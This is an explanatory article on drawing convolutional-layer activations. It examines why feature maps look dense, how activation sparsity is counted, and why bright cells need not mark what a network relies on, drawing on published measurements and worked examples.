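# Visualising convolutional layer activations and the problem of dense non-zero values

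## What a convolutional layer produces and how it is drawn

A convolutional neural network is a computer model, used mostly on images, that passes its input through a series of layers to reach an answer such as "cat" or "espresso". Each layer takes in a block of numbers and outputs another. The convolutional layers apply small sets of learned weights at every position of the image. Their output keeps the image's layout, so a number near the top left of the output depends on pixels near the top left of the image. This makes it possible to draw the output as a picture, which is the simplest way to look inside the network.

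A picture of a convolutional layer's output is often hard to read. Many of the values are not zero, so large parts of the picture are bright, and a viewer cannot easily tell which parts of the image the network used. Whether the non-zero values cause this depends partly on how the layer computes them and partly on how they are converted to colours.

### From filter to feature map

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A filter is a small block of weights that covers a patch of all three grids at once. A typical first-layer filter in CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, the notes of a Stanford course, is 5 pixels wide, 5 high and 3 deep, which makes 75 weights. The layer lays the filter over a patch, multiplies each weight by the image value under it and adds up the products. It then adds one more learned number,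 the bias, and the sum is one output value. The layer shifts the filter and repeats the calculation until it has covered the whole image. In symbols, filter *k* gives, at row *i* and column *j*,

$$z_k(i,j) = b_k + \sum_{c}\sum_{u=0}^{F-1}\sum_{v=0}^{F-1} w_k(u,v,c)\;x(iS+u,\;jS+v,\;c)$$

Here *x* is the input, *c* runs over its grids, *F* is the width and height of the filter, and *w* and *b* are the filter's weights and bias. *S* is the stride, the number of pixels the filter moves at each step. Designers often add a border of zeros *P* pixels wide around the input, called padding, so the output does not shrink. An input of width *W* then gives an output of width (*W* − *F* + 2*P*)/*S* + 1.

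The notes work through a tiny case: a 5 by 5 image with three grids, a border of one zero, a 3 by 3 filter, a stride of 2 and a bias of 1. In the top-left corner the products add up to 0 in the first grid, −1 in the second and −4 in the third. With the bias, that makes −4. The nine positions together give the grid on the left:

```
before ReLU         after ReLU
-4   -4    8         0    0    8
-4    4   -5         0    4    0
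 7   -1    2         7    0    2
```

An activation is the number that a unit outputs for a given input, and the grid of activations from one filter is called a feature map, or activation map. The grid on the right shows the values after ReLU (rectified linear unit), the function max(0, *z*), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. All nine entries on the left are non-zero, but only four on the right are, so in this toy case ReLU lowers the density, the share of non-zero entries, from 100% to 44%. The share of zeros is called the sparsity. Most convolutional layers are followed by ReLU or a similar function, so it matters whether a drawing shows the values before or after that step.

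A layer has many filters, and each one produces its own feature map, also called a channel. Training sets the filters' weights, so nobody chooses what they respond to. First-layer filters usually respond to edges or blotches of colour, and filters in later layers to larger patterns such as wheels or honeycombs.

Between convolutional layers many networks place a pooling layer, which shrinks each feature map separately. The most common kind cuts the map into squares of two by two and keeps the largest of the four numbers, so it discards 75% of them. Stacking layers also widens the part of the image that can affect a single activation, which is that activation's receptive field. With 3 by 3 filters and a stride of 1, the receptive field measures 3 by 3 pixels in the first layer, 5 by 5 in the second and 7 by 7 in the third. (Some authors, CS231n among them, also use the term for the size of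 the filter itself.)

### How much there is to look at

VGG16 is a standard example of how many values a convolutional layer can produce. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced it as one of a family of networks that sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Of its 16 layers with weights, 13 are convolutional. These use 3 by 3 filters with a stride of 1 and a padding of 1, so each keeps the grid the same size. The input photograph is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels, which makes about 150,000 values. The first layer has 64 filters and turns the photograph into 64 feature maps of 224 by 224, which contain about 3.2 million values.

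Deeper in the network, the maps get smaller and more numerous. The last three convolutional layers have 512 channels each, with maps of 14 by 14 entries. Across all 13 convolutional layers, VGG16 produces 4,224 feature maps for one photograph, with about 13.5 million entries in total. The book chapter *Learned Features* counts more than 5,000 channels in Inception V1, another well-known network, and lists the large number of units among the drawbacks of inspecting networks this way. With thousands of maps per image, viewers skim rather than study each one closely, and skimming works only if the few maps and positions that matter stand out.

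### Tiles, overlays and colour scales

The usual drawing is a sheet of tiles, one per channel, with each activation shown as a grey or coloured dot. *Interpreting what ConvNets learn*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, gives code that does this for a small network trained to tell dogs from cats. For a picture of a cat, the first layer gives 32 tiles of 178 by 178, and the last convolutional layer gives 512 tiles of 7 by 7. One first-layer tile appears to mark diagonal edges. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) presents a tool that also draws activations for live video, so a user can move in front of a camera and watch which tiles change. Lecture slides from KTH (2017), a Swedish university, reproduce one of the paper's pictures, a 13 by 13 map from channel 151 of the fifth convolutional layer that responds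 to the faces of people and animals. The network had no "face" class to learn, so this example shows that looking at raw maps can sometimes reveal features that are not among a network's classes.

Another way is to enlarge a single map to the size of the image and lay it over the image, which makes it easier to see what lies under an active position. Each cell of a 7 by 7 map stretched over a 224 by 224 image covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, so any finer detail in the overlay comes from the enlargement, not the network. *Learned Features* describes a strict version of the overlay from Network Dissection, a method that matches channels with human concepts. This method enlarges the map and marks only the positions whose activation exceeds a threshold, set so that only 0.5% of the channel's activations over a large collection of images pass it. The result is clean only because the method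 discards nearly all the activations, as well as the strength of those that remain.

Sheets of tiles have a less visible problem, which comes from the way the code picks the colours. Activations have no fixed upper limit, while a screen shows shades from 0 to 255, so some rule has to convert one into the other. The code in Deep Learning with Python does it for each tile separately. It subtracts the tile's own mean μ, divides by the tile's own standard deviation σ (a measure of spread), and then fits the result to the screen:

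$$\text{shade} = 128 + 64\cdot\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma}, \quad \text{cut off at 0 and 255}$$

Suppose that a second channel produces the same pattern as the small feature map above, but a hundred times weaker. Its mean and its standard deviation are then a hundred times smaller too, the factor cancels, and the two tiles come out identical. Stretching each tile between its own lowest and highest value, another common rule, has the same effect. On a scale that both tiles share, here from 0 to 8, the weak map all but vanishes:

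| Strong map: activation | Weak map: activation | Shade in both tiles, each rescaled separately | Strong map, shared scale | Weak map, shared scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 79 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 121 | 64 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 163 | 128 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.07 | 226 | 223 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 247 | 255 | 3 |

In the top row, separate rescaling gives shade 79 to an activation of exactly zero, well above the darkest shade. Zero would get a different shade in another tile, because the shade depends on the tile's mean and spread. The exception is channels that are zero everywhere, which the code leaves at shade 0. Zero therefore has no fixed shade on the sheet, so a viewer cannot judge by eye how dense a map is, or even where its zeros are. Part of the impression that "everything is lit up" can come from the way the maps are drawn.

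*CNN Explainer* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020), a teaching tool that shows a small ten-class network in a web browser, instead draws its maps on a shared colour scale that runs from red to blue with white at zero. Positive and negative values are therefore easy to tell apart, and zero looks the same in every map. A legend stays on the screen, and users can change the scale's range to compare activations within different groups of layers. However, one strong map stretches the scale for its whole group, which makes weaker maps fade towards white. Those weak maps can still matter, because the next layer can multiply them by large weights. Rescaling each map separately is a reasonable way to see the pattern in each channel, but a bad way to compare channels.

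### Two meanings of "attend"

People who draw feature maps often say they want to see what the network "attends to". The phrase has both an informal and a technical meaning, and papers switch between them.

Informally, a network attends to the inputs that affect its output. Grimm, Arumugam and colleagues (2017) use the word this way in *Modeling Latent Attention Within Neural Networks*. Their method highlights which parts of the input are critical to the output of an arbitrary trained network. They call the resulting pictures "attention masks", although the network need not contain any part called attention. The "visualization of attention" section of *VanillaNet* (2023) shows heat maps of two convolutional networks. A heat map (or saliency map) is laid over the input and colours each region by its estimated effect on the output. In this sense, every network that uses its input attends to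 something, and we have to measure the network to find out what.

In the technical sense, attention is a trained layer that a designer builds into a network. The layer multiplies each position of the feature maps by a weight, and the grid of weights it produces for one input is the attention mask. *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds two such layers to a program that plays Atari games, one in the branch that picks the next move and one in the branch that estimates how well the game is going. The two layers produce different masks for the same screen. Without them, the program would be an ordinary game-playing network with no mask to draw.

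A mask is easier to interpret than a feature map, because a weight of zero sets every channel at that position to zero. A zero in a feature map applies to only one channel, and others may still be active at the same position. However, the survey *Attention Mechanisms in Computer Vision* (2021) states that drawn attention maps give only "an intuitive feel for what is happening" rather than a precise understanding.

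### The argument against ordinary feature maps

The complaint about dense maps amounts to a short argument:

1. Most entries of ordinary feature maps are non-zero.
2. A map shows what the network attends to only if it is near zero everywhere else.
3. Therefore ordinary feature maps cannot show what the network attends to.

"Attends to" must be meant informally here. In the technical sense, the conclusion would be trivially true, because a network without an attention layer has no mask for its feature maps to show.

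The claim about non-zero entries can be checked by counting them, and the count can differ between layers and before and after ReLU. There is also a gap between the two premises, because an activation of 0.001 is both non-zero and near zero. A map could therefore be completely dense and still meet the condition in the second premise. A defender of the argument has to show that the unwanted entries are large as well as numerous.

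The second premise gets much of its appeal from attention masks. *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (2017) argues for them in a driving network, where the attention model directly identifies areas of the image that did not affect the output because the model masked them out. Near-zero values in a mask therefore mark what the network left unused. Applying this to feature maps assumes that the size of an activation indicates how much its position matters for the output, which the formula for a convolutional layer does not guarantee.

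## How many entries are non-zero, and why

A short program can count non-zero entries to test the first premise of the argument against feature maps, but the result depends on which entries it counts together and which values it treats as zero. Researchers have made both choices differently, so two results for the same layer can differ without either being wrong.

### Three ways to count the same layer

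One can compute density, the share of non-zero entries, in three directions:

- across the positions of one channel, for one image, which tells how full a single tile on the sheet is;
- across the channels at one position, for one image, which tells how many tiles are lit at the same spot;
- across images, for one unit (one channel at one position), which tells how often that entry is non-zero at all.

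Averaged over a whole layer and many images, density is the same in all three directions, so the average doesn't show how the non-zero entries are arranged. A layer with 100 channels can average 10% density in several ways. If ten channels are non-zero everywhere and the other ninety are blank, the layer is sparse across channels, but each of the ten active maps is completely dense and marks no location. If all 100 channels are non-zero over the same tenth of the image, every map is sparse and easy to read, but every channel is active at those positions. A layer that is non-zero everywhere on one image in ten and blank on the rest also averages 10%. Density across positions matters most for the complaint about feature maps, because that complaint is about the individual tiles.

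Layers with a few full maps among many blank ones do not seem to be typical. Potgieter, Mouton and Davel (2025), in *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations*, counted zeros in each channel over 5,000 images in two kinds of convolutional network. In most layers, the channels had similar shares of zeros. Li, You and colleagues (2023), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, measured density across inputs in T5, a language model that is not convolutional. They ran 800 text samples through it and recorded how often each unit of one layer was active. A few units were active about half the time and around 93.5% were active less than a tenth of the time. None stayed at zero throughout, so which units in that layer are zero changes from input to input.

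### What to treat as zero

Potgieter and colleagues count only exact zeros, although they acknowledge that very small values may matter just as little to the network. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses a cut-off. It studies a game-playing program and treats a unit as active if its average value after ReLU exceeds 0.01. It tests this cut-off by switching off the units on one side of it and measuring how well the program still plays.

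Some check of this kind is necessary because the size of an activation is partly arbitrary. Suppose
we divide one filter's weights and bias by 1,000 and multiply the next layer's weights for that channel by 1,000. With ReLU in between, the network's outputs and the number of exact zeros stay the same, but the whole channel may now fall below 0.01.

Relative measures avoid the cut-off by comparing channels with each other. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, use the Hoyer index, which is 0 when all channels are equally active and 1 when only one is. For the activations *a*₁ to *a*<sub>D</sub> of *D* channels it is

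$$\text{Hoyer} = \frac{\sqrt{D} - \sum_l |a_l| \,/ \sqrt{\sum_l a_l^2}}{\sqrt{D}-1}$$

Huesmann, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Activation Sparsity on Overfitting in Convolutional Neural Networks*, define another measure, neural activation sparsity. They take the values of all *D* channels at one position, before ReLU, and turn them into shares that add up to 1. From the shares they compute the entropy *H*, a measure of how evenly the activity is spread:

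$$p_l = \frac{e^{a_l}}{\sum_m e^{a_m}}, \qquad H = -\sum_l p_l \ln p_l, \qquad s = 1 - \frac{e^{H}}{D}$$

*e<sup>H</sup>* is roughly the number of channels that share the activity. If all channels have the same value, *e<sup>H</sup>* equals *D* and the sparsity *s* is 0. If one channel has nearly all the activity, *s* approaches 1 − 1/*D*, which is 0.75 for four channels. Computing *s* at every position gives a map of density, which shows that many channels are strongly active at edges and in textured areas. The same formula can also serve as a penalty during training.

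The measures can disagree sharply even about four numbers:

| Four channels at one position | Non-zero | Above 0.01 | Hoyer index | Neural activation sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 0, 0, 0 | 25% | 25% | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 5, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 | 100% | 25% | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 5, 1, 1, 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

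The top two rows would look the same on a screen, but the share of non-zero entries rises from 25% to 100%. Dividing the values 5, 1, 1, 1 by ten gives 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1. This leaves the Hoyer index unchanged but lowers neural activation sparsity from 0.68 to 0.02, because the exponentials depend on absolute size. Two layers can therefore differ in neural activation sparsity because of the scale of their values as well as the pattern.

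The premise is about "non-zero" entries, so counting exact zeros is the right way to test it. The other measures help determine whether the non-zero entries are large enough to make a visualisation hard to read.

### Where the non-zero values come from

In an ordinary photograph nearly every pixel is non-zero, so the first layer has no empty regions to preserve. Drawings can be sparser. Each handwritten digit in MNIST, a standard test set, has 784 pixels, of which on average only 150 are non-zero, according to *Spatially-sparse convolutional neural networks* (Graham, 2014).

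Convolution spreads non-zero values. A 3 by 3 filter covers a single non-zero pixel from nine different placements, so up to nine outputs become non-zero. With each further layer the block grows as the receptive field does, to 25 positions, then 49, and (2*n* + 1)² after *n* layers. In *Submanifold Sparse Convolutional Networks*, Graham and van der Maaten (2017) wanted to save computation on pen strokes and 3D scans. They expected the spread to destroy sparsity almost at once in residual networks, a common type with many layers. However, the block size is an upper limit, because ReLU sets negative values to zero. If a filter's weights are all negative, for example, a positive pixel produces nine negative sums, and ReLU sets them all to zero.

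A positive bias can make every entry in a map non-zero even when the image is empty. If every input is zero, all the products in the sum are zero and only the bias is left. ReLU leaves a positive bias unchanged, so the whole map takes on that one non-zero value, which the next layer processes like any other input. Graham calls this the ground state of the layer and notes that it is generally non-zero.

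A background of this kind is dense but carries no information about location, and a network can work about as well without it. Graham and van der Maaten trained networks to recognise 3,755 handwritten Chinese characters, once with ordinary convolutions and once with a version that treats the background as exactly zero. The smaller network misread 4.15% of characters with the background and 4.11% without it, and the larger one misread 3.45% and 3.47%.

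Before ReLU, each entry is the sum of dozens or thousands of products plus a bias. This sum is almost never exactly zero, so the map is close to 100% dense whatever the network has learned. ReLU keeps only the positive sums, as the survey *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) explains, so the density after ReLU is the share of sums that are positive. With random weights, about half the sums are positive, and Li and colleagues measured a density of about 50% in T5 before training. In a trained network, anything that shifts the sums up or down can move the density away from one half.

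Batch normalisation, a step that many networks place between the convolution and ReLU, moves them directly. For each channel it subtracts the mean μ, divides by the standard deviation σ, and applies two learned numbers γ and β:

$$z' = \gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

The new values have mean β and standard deviation |γ|. If they roughly follow a bell curve, the ratio of β to |γ| determines the share of entries that are non-zero after ReLU. The share is 50% when β is zero, 16% when β is one standard deviation below zero, and 84% when β is one standard deviation above. Training can push β either way, so the formula doesn't make maps denser or sparser in general.

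Experiments by Potgieter and colleagues fit this. They trained each network with and without batch normalisation, using four random starting points for each version. In a small network with four convolutional layers, trained on MNIST, batch normalisation led to fewer zeros in every layer but the last. In VGG-16, trained on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, it led to more zeros. They suggest that the data or the network's design may explain the reversal, but they changed both at once, so the experiment cannot show which was responsible.

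Residual networks have another source of non-zero values, because a residual block adds its input to the output of its convolutions before the final ReLU. Suppose the convolutions give −2 at some position. Without the addition, ReLU would turn that into 0, but if the block's input there is 3, the sum is 1 and the entry stays non-zero. The input has usually been through a ReLU already, in which case it cannot be negative. For given convolution results, the addition can then turn zeros into non-zeros but not the reverse. Training may partly compensate by making the convolution results more negative.

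Max pooling also raises the share of non-zero entries, because the largest of four neighbouring values is zero only if all four are. If 62% of entries were zero, scattered independently, only 0.62⁴ or about 15% would be zero after pooling. In *Compressing DMA Engine*, Rhu, O'Connor and colleagues (2017) found that pooling always raised the share of non-zero activations in AlexNet, an early image classifier. They also found that zeros cluster together, so the effect is smaller than this calculation suggests.

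Finally, some networks do not use ReLU at all. Swish and GELU are smooth functions of similar shape:

$$\text{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad \text{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$$

Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. For an input of −1, ReLU gives 0 and GELU gives about −0.16. For −3, GELU gives about −0.004 and Swish about −0.14. Apart from rounding, GELU and Swish are zero only when the input is exactly zero, so nearly every entry counts as non-zero, including many that are tiny.

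*Bug or Feature$^2$* (2026) shows how much the density of such networks depends on how it is defined. In a network without convolutions that used GELU, 2.6% of activations were zero. After the researchers replaced GELU with ReLU and trained for one more pass through the data, 70.4% were zero, and accuracy went from 51.49% to 51.55%. Before the change, 63.2% of the sums were negative, so most of the new zeros had been small negative values. Across the models converted this way, zeros made up 55 to 74% of activations, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Counting exact zeros would therefore make the GELU and ReLU versions of such a network look very different, though they do nearly the same thing.

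### What the counts show

Hardware researchers made many of the counts, because a chip can skip multiplications by zero or compress the zeros away. Rhu and colleagues measured six networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs: AlexNet, OverFeat, NiN, VGG, SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet. *Speeding up Convolutional Neural Networks By Exploiting the Sparsity of Rectifier Units* (Shi and Chu, 2017) records the zeros after every ReLU in LeNet, AlexNet and GoogLeNet after each of 40 passes through the training data. *Spending Your Winning Lottery Better After Drawing It* (Jaiswal, Ma and colleagues, 2021) has the most detailed comparison of ReLU and Swish in one convolutional network. It uses ResNet-18, a residual network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

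| Network | What the count covers | Exact zeros | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six ImageNet networks | all of training, average over the networks | 62% (maximum 93%) | Rhu and colleagues |
| AlexNet | whole network, weighted by map size | 49.4% | Rhu and colleagues |
| AlexNet | first convolutional layer | 48–52% | Rhu and colleagues |
| LeNet, AlexNet, GoogLeNet | individual ReLU layers during training | about 50–95% | Shi and Chu |
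| ResNet-18 with ReLU, pruned | layer 1 | 27–36% | Jaiswal and colleagues |
| ResNet-18 with ReLU, pruned | layer 2 | 37–51% | Jaiswal and colleagues |
| ResNet-18 with ReLU, pruned | layer 3 | 40–62% | Jaiswal and colleagues |
| ResNet-18 with ReLU, pruned | layer 4 | 53–66% | Jaiswal and colleagues |
| ResNet-18 with Swish, pruned | all four layers | 0.16–0.39% | Jaiswal and colleagues |

The 62% is an average over the whole of training. In every AlexNet layer but the first, density fell steeply at the start, then slowly rose again as accuracy improved, so a finished network may have fewer zeros than the average. Rhu and colleagues also drew AlexNet's maps with zeros in black and everything else in white. This shows density at a glance, unlike tiles with separately rescaled colours, but an activation of 0.001 looks the same as one of 8.

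The ResNet-18 figures need a different caution because they all come from pruned networks. Jaiswal and colleagues had removed between 20% and 97% of the weights from each network they compared. In the network closest to intact, with 20% removed, the share of zeros under ReLU rose from 29% in layer 1 to 49%, 62% and 66% in the layers after it. The most heavily pruned networks had fewer zeros in the deeper layers, so pruning does affect the count, but it can hardly explain the gap between ReLU and Swish, which is very large at every level of pruning.

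Sparsity rises with depth in several of these measurements. Rhu and colleagues found later convolutional layers generally sparser than earlier ones, and Huesmann and colleagues found the same with their relative measure. Rhu and colleagues hypothesise that early layers respond to edges and colours, which nearly every image contains, while later layers respond to things that only some classes have. This explanation is plausible, but the trend has exceptions. In the VGG-16 networks that Potgieter and colleagues trained without batch normalisation, the share of zeros dropped markedly in the final layers.

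A large share of zeros does not necessarily mean that a network has learned to pick out what matters. Li and colleagues studied ViT, an image network built from attention layers instead of convolutions, and replaced its GELU with ReLU so they could count zeros. After training, only 6.3% of the activations they counted were non-zero. When they trained it on images with completely random labels, which left no connection between image and label to learn, fewer than 10% of activations were still non-zero in every layer. Potgieter and colleagues found no consistent link between zeros and accuracy in their two convolutional networks. Batch normalisation improved accuracy on new images in both, but it raised the share of zeros in one and lowered it in the other.

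Most of these convolutional networks are old by the standards of the field. ConvNeXt, a convolutional design from 2022, replaced ReLU with GELU and batch normalisation with layer normalisation, according to *EmoNeXt* (2025), which adapts it to recognise facial expressions. The formula for GELU implies that almost none of its outputs are exactly zero. It does not establish how many are close to zero, and the 70% in *Bug or Feature$^2$* comes from a network without convolutions, so applying that figure to ConvNeXt would be a guess.

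Most entries are therefore non-zero in practically any convolutional network if the maps show values before the activation function. The same is true after the activation function if it is Swish or GELU. For ReLU networks, it depends on the layer. In the first layer, 64 to 73% of entries were non-zero in the pruned ResNet-18, and about half were in AlexNet. Most entries are zero in many deeper layers and on average across the six ImageNet networks.

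### Why 62% zeros is not enough

Most entries are zero, but the maps are still hard to read because so many non-zero entries remain. If 62% of VGG16's 13.5 million entries for one photograph are zero, about 5.1 million are non-zero. The table below applies the same percentage to single maps and positions, and adds the maximum of 93% for comparison. The numbers are only illustrations, because real layers differ from these averages.

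| Part of VGG16 | Entries | Non-zero at 62% zeros | Non-zero at 93% zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| One map in the first layer | 50,176 | about 19,000 | about 3,500 |
| One map in the last convolutional layer | 196 | about 74 | about 14 |
| All channels at one position of that last layer | 512 | about 195 | about 36 |
| The whole last convolutional layer | 100,352 | about 38,000 | about 7,000 |

A single map with 14 active cells out of 196 is readable, but the last layer has 512 maps, and their active cells fall in different places. At 62% zeros, about 195 channels are active at each position on average. If the zeros were independent, the chance that a given position is blank in every channel would be 0.62 to the power of 512, or about 1 in 10¹⁰⁶. Even at 93% zeros, it would be less than one in a quadrillion. Zeros cluster in practice, so blank positions must be more common than that, but the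 maps together will still tend to cover the entire image. For an average of one active channel per position, 99.8% of the layer's entries would have to be zero.

The argument only needs many entries to be non-zero, rather than most, and that weaker claim fits all the counts from convolutional networks. But the counts don't measure how large the non-zero entries are, and a viewer can ignore a great many faint ones.

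## Why an active position is not proof of attention

A single bright cell in a feature map can mark something that barely affects the output, so a nearly blank map with a few bright cells does not prove that the network attended to those positions. People who accept the second premise of the argument against feature maps tend to believe that it does. That premise, that a map shows what the network attends to only if it is near zero everywhere else, is also wrong, because researchers have correctly read maps that contain almost no zeros.

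The premise is too strict, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a 7 by 7 map has the value 3 in 48 cells and 9 in the remaining one. The map is 100% dense, but the odd cell is easy to find because the background is uniform. Graham's ground state is a background of this kind. The premise could be weakened to require only that the map be nearly constant outside the cells that stand out, but it would still assume that those cells are the ones that matter.

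### Large activations with small effects

The network multiplies an activation by a weight before using it. In the simplest case, the feature maps feed straight into the score for one class:

$$\text{score} = b + \sum_{c}\sum_{i,j} w_c(i,j)\;a_c(i,j)$$

Here *a<sub>c</sub>*(*i*, *j*) is the activation of channel *c* at row *i* and column *j*, *w<sub>c</sub>*(*i*, *j*) is its weight for that class, and *b* is a bias. Each entry contributes its activation times its weight, for example:

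| Entry | Activation | Weight | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| C | 3.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

On a shared colour scale, A is the brightest and B is hard to see, but B contributes 16 times as much as A to the score. C is bright but lowers the score, so it counts as evidence against the class. If every other entry in A's map were zero, A would stand out clearly but still have little effect on the score.

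Activations in trained networks do differ this much in scale. Yosinski and colleagues compared first-layer edge filters in four separately trained networks, averaging activations over a large set of photographs and all positions. After ReLU, the five filters for the coarsest patterns averaged 90, and the five for the finest averaged 5.4. The researchers hypothesise that the weights following the fine filters may be larger, which would allow both groups to have a similar influence on the second layer. If so, a shared colour scale makes fine edges look about 17 times weaker than coarse ones, even though the network may rely on both equally.

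When more layers lie between an activation and the score, no single weight links the two. The derivative of the score with respect to the activation gives the effect of a small change, and it depends on which later units are above zero. The same activation in the same channel can therefore matter in one image and not in another. Some heat-map methods account for this by weighting each feature map by its estimated effect on a class.

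An entry can also contribute to the score without affecting the decision. If the leading class is ahead by 10, removing B's contribution of 0.8 does not change which class wins. Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability in Action*, found something similar in VPT, a program that plays the video game Minecraft. VPT combines a convolutional network with attention layers that draw on its last 128 video frames. Some of the attention outputs show easily visible patterns, such as one that changes whenever the player's view tilts upwards. When the researchers switched off single attention outputs, the program's actions changed only if it had been uncertain between them. With a tree right in front of it, VPT often attacks with a probability above 99.99%, so any one output can do little to change its action. The result is only a parallel to feature maps, since the researchers tested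 attention outputs.

### Information in the zeros

A zero adds nothing to the sums in the next layer, but it can still affect the network's output. Suppose a unit in the next layer has a bias of 1, a weight of −1 on some channel, and no other inputs. If the channel is at 0, the unit outputs 1. If the channel is at 2, the sum is −1 and ReLU turns it into 0. The unit is active in the first case because the channel is at 0, yet a drawing of the channel would be dark at that position.

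Szymanski, McCane and Atkinson (2019), in *Switched linear projections for neural network interpretability*, give a general account of what inactive units do. For one particular image, we can delete every unit that outputs zero without changing the result. Because ReLU leaves positive sums unchanged, what remains is a chain of multiplications and additions, and it collapses into a single weighted sum of the pixels:

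$$v(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{x}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{w}}(\mathbf{x}) + \hat{b}(\mathbf{x})$$

Here *v* is the value of any unit before ReLU, **x** is the image, and **ŵ** and *b̂* are the combined weights and bias. These last two depend on **x** because another image may switch off different units, which leaves a different chain. The zeros thus help determine which weights the network applies to the pixels. If no unit ever switched off, the same weights would apply to every image, and the network could do no more than a single layer.

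Besides this theorem, Szymanski and colleagues hypothesise that the patterns in an image that switch units off are as meaningful as those that switch them on. To draw these patterns, they separate the active units of a hidden layer from the inactive ones and extract the strongest patterns from each group. In a small network trained on CIFAR-10, the inactive units produced finely detailed pictures. Support for this hypothesis is weak so far. The researchers checked whether pictures from the output layer change when the network is untrained or trained on random labels, but they did not check pictures from inactive hidden units.

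If they are right, a lot of material is missing from ordinary drawings. On average, 48% of the units in VGG16 were inactive for an ImageNet photograph. In the small network the figure was 83% after training on MNIST and 81% after training on CIFAR-10. (They also class units that lose out in max pooling as inactive, whatever their value, so these figures can be higher than the share of exact zeros.)

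Unlike a zero in an attention mask, a zero in a feature map is a measurement. It means the filter's pattern was absent or too weak at that position, and the network can use this result like any other.

### What one cell of a deep map covers

Even when an activation matters, its place in the map only roughly indicates a place in the image. The standard network for playing Atari video games is small enough to work this out in full. It takes in a screen of 84 by 84 pixels and has three convolutional layers without padding. If *F<sub>n</sub>* and *S<sub>n</sub>* are the filter width and stride of layer *n*, the width *r<sub>n</sub>* of its receptive field and the distance *d<sub>n</sub>* in pixels between neighbouring cells are

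$$r_n = r_{n-1} + (F_n - 1)\,d_{n-1}, \qquad d_n = d_{n-1}\,S_n, \qquad r_0 = d_0 = 1$$

| Layer | Filter | Stride | Feature map | Receptive field of one cell | Distance between cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 by 8 | 4 | 20 by 20 | 8 by 8 | 4 pixels |
| 2 | 4 by 4 | 2 | 9 by 9 | 20 by 20 | 8 pixels |
| 3 | 3 by 3 | 1 | 7 by 7 | 36 by 36 | 8 pixels |

A cell in the last map can depend on 36 by 36 pixels, which is 1,296 of the screen's 7,056 pixels, or about 18%. The cells in the first, fourth and seventh columns cover pixel columns 1 to 36, 25 to 60 and 49 to 84, and the rows work the same way. The nine cells marked here therefore cover the entire screen between them:

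```
x  .  .  x  .  .  x
.  .  .  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .  .  .
x  .  .  x  .  .  x
.  .  .  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .  .  .
x  .  .  x  .  .  x
```

A map that is active only in these nine cells has 82% zeros and looks selective, but the cells' receptive fields together cover the whole screen. A pixel in the very corner lies in the receptive field of only one cell, while a pixel in the middle lies in those of 25 of the 49 cells, so one small object there can activate half the map.

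An overlay hides how large an area each cell can depend on, because stretching the activation map to the size of the screen turns each cell into a square of 12 by 12 pixels, a ninth of that area. Near the edges, the square is also off-centre within the cell's receptive field. For example, the top-left cell's square covers pixels 1 to 12 in each direction, but its receptive field covers pixels 1 to 36, so the centre of the field is 12 pixels further right and 12 further down.

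The receptive field contains every pixel that can affect a cell, but the cell usually depends more on the middle of the field than on its edges. In the Atari network, a pixel at the centre of the field is connected to the cell by 16 routes through the intermediate layers, while a pixel in the corner has only one. The weights on those routes also matter, so the map alone cannot show which part of the 36 by 36 pixel field caused the activation.

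Maps from early layers locate things much better. In *Exploring the Deep Feature Space of a Cell Classification Neural Network*, Webb, Lei and colleagues (2018) visualised the activations of a network that distinguishes two kinds of white blood cell. They found that viewing the maps directly works well in the early layers, where the maps are still large and not too pixelated. But these layers also tend to be the densest. By the time the maps get sparser, each position in them covers a large part of the image.

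### Channels that respond to several things

A viewer also has to know what a channel responds to. Yosinski and colleagues describe a channel in the fifth convolutional layer of their network that responds most strongly to dog faces. In one test scene, it also responded to the flowers on a blanket. A channel that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. When this channel has one active cell and zeros everywhere else, the cause may be a dog or a flower, and a viewer cannot tell which from the zeros.

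Polysemantic channels are easy to miss. Researchers often label a channel by collecting the images that activate it most. The nine image patches that activated this channel most contained no flowers, so anyone who relied on them would have labelled it a dog-face detector.

The opposite also occurs: a network can spread one thing over several channels, which is known as a distributed code. A small invented example has both problems at once:

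| In the image | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog face | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Flower | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Channel 2 is polysemantic, and the code for each object is distributed over two channels. The three channels together identify the object, but a sheet of tiles shows each one separately. With 512 channels, nobody can find the right combinations by eye. One explanation for such codes is superposition, the hypothesis that networks use overlapping combinations to store more features than they have channels.

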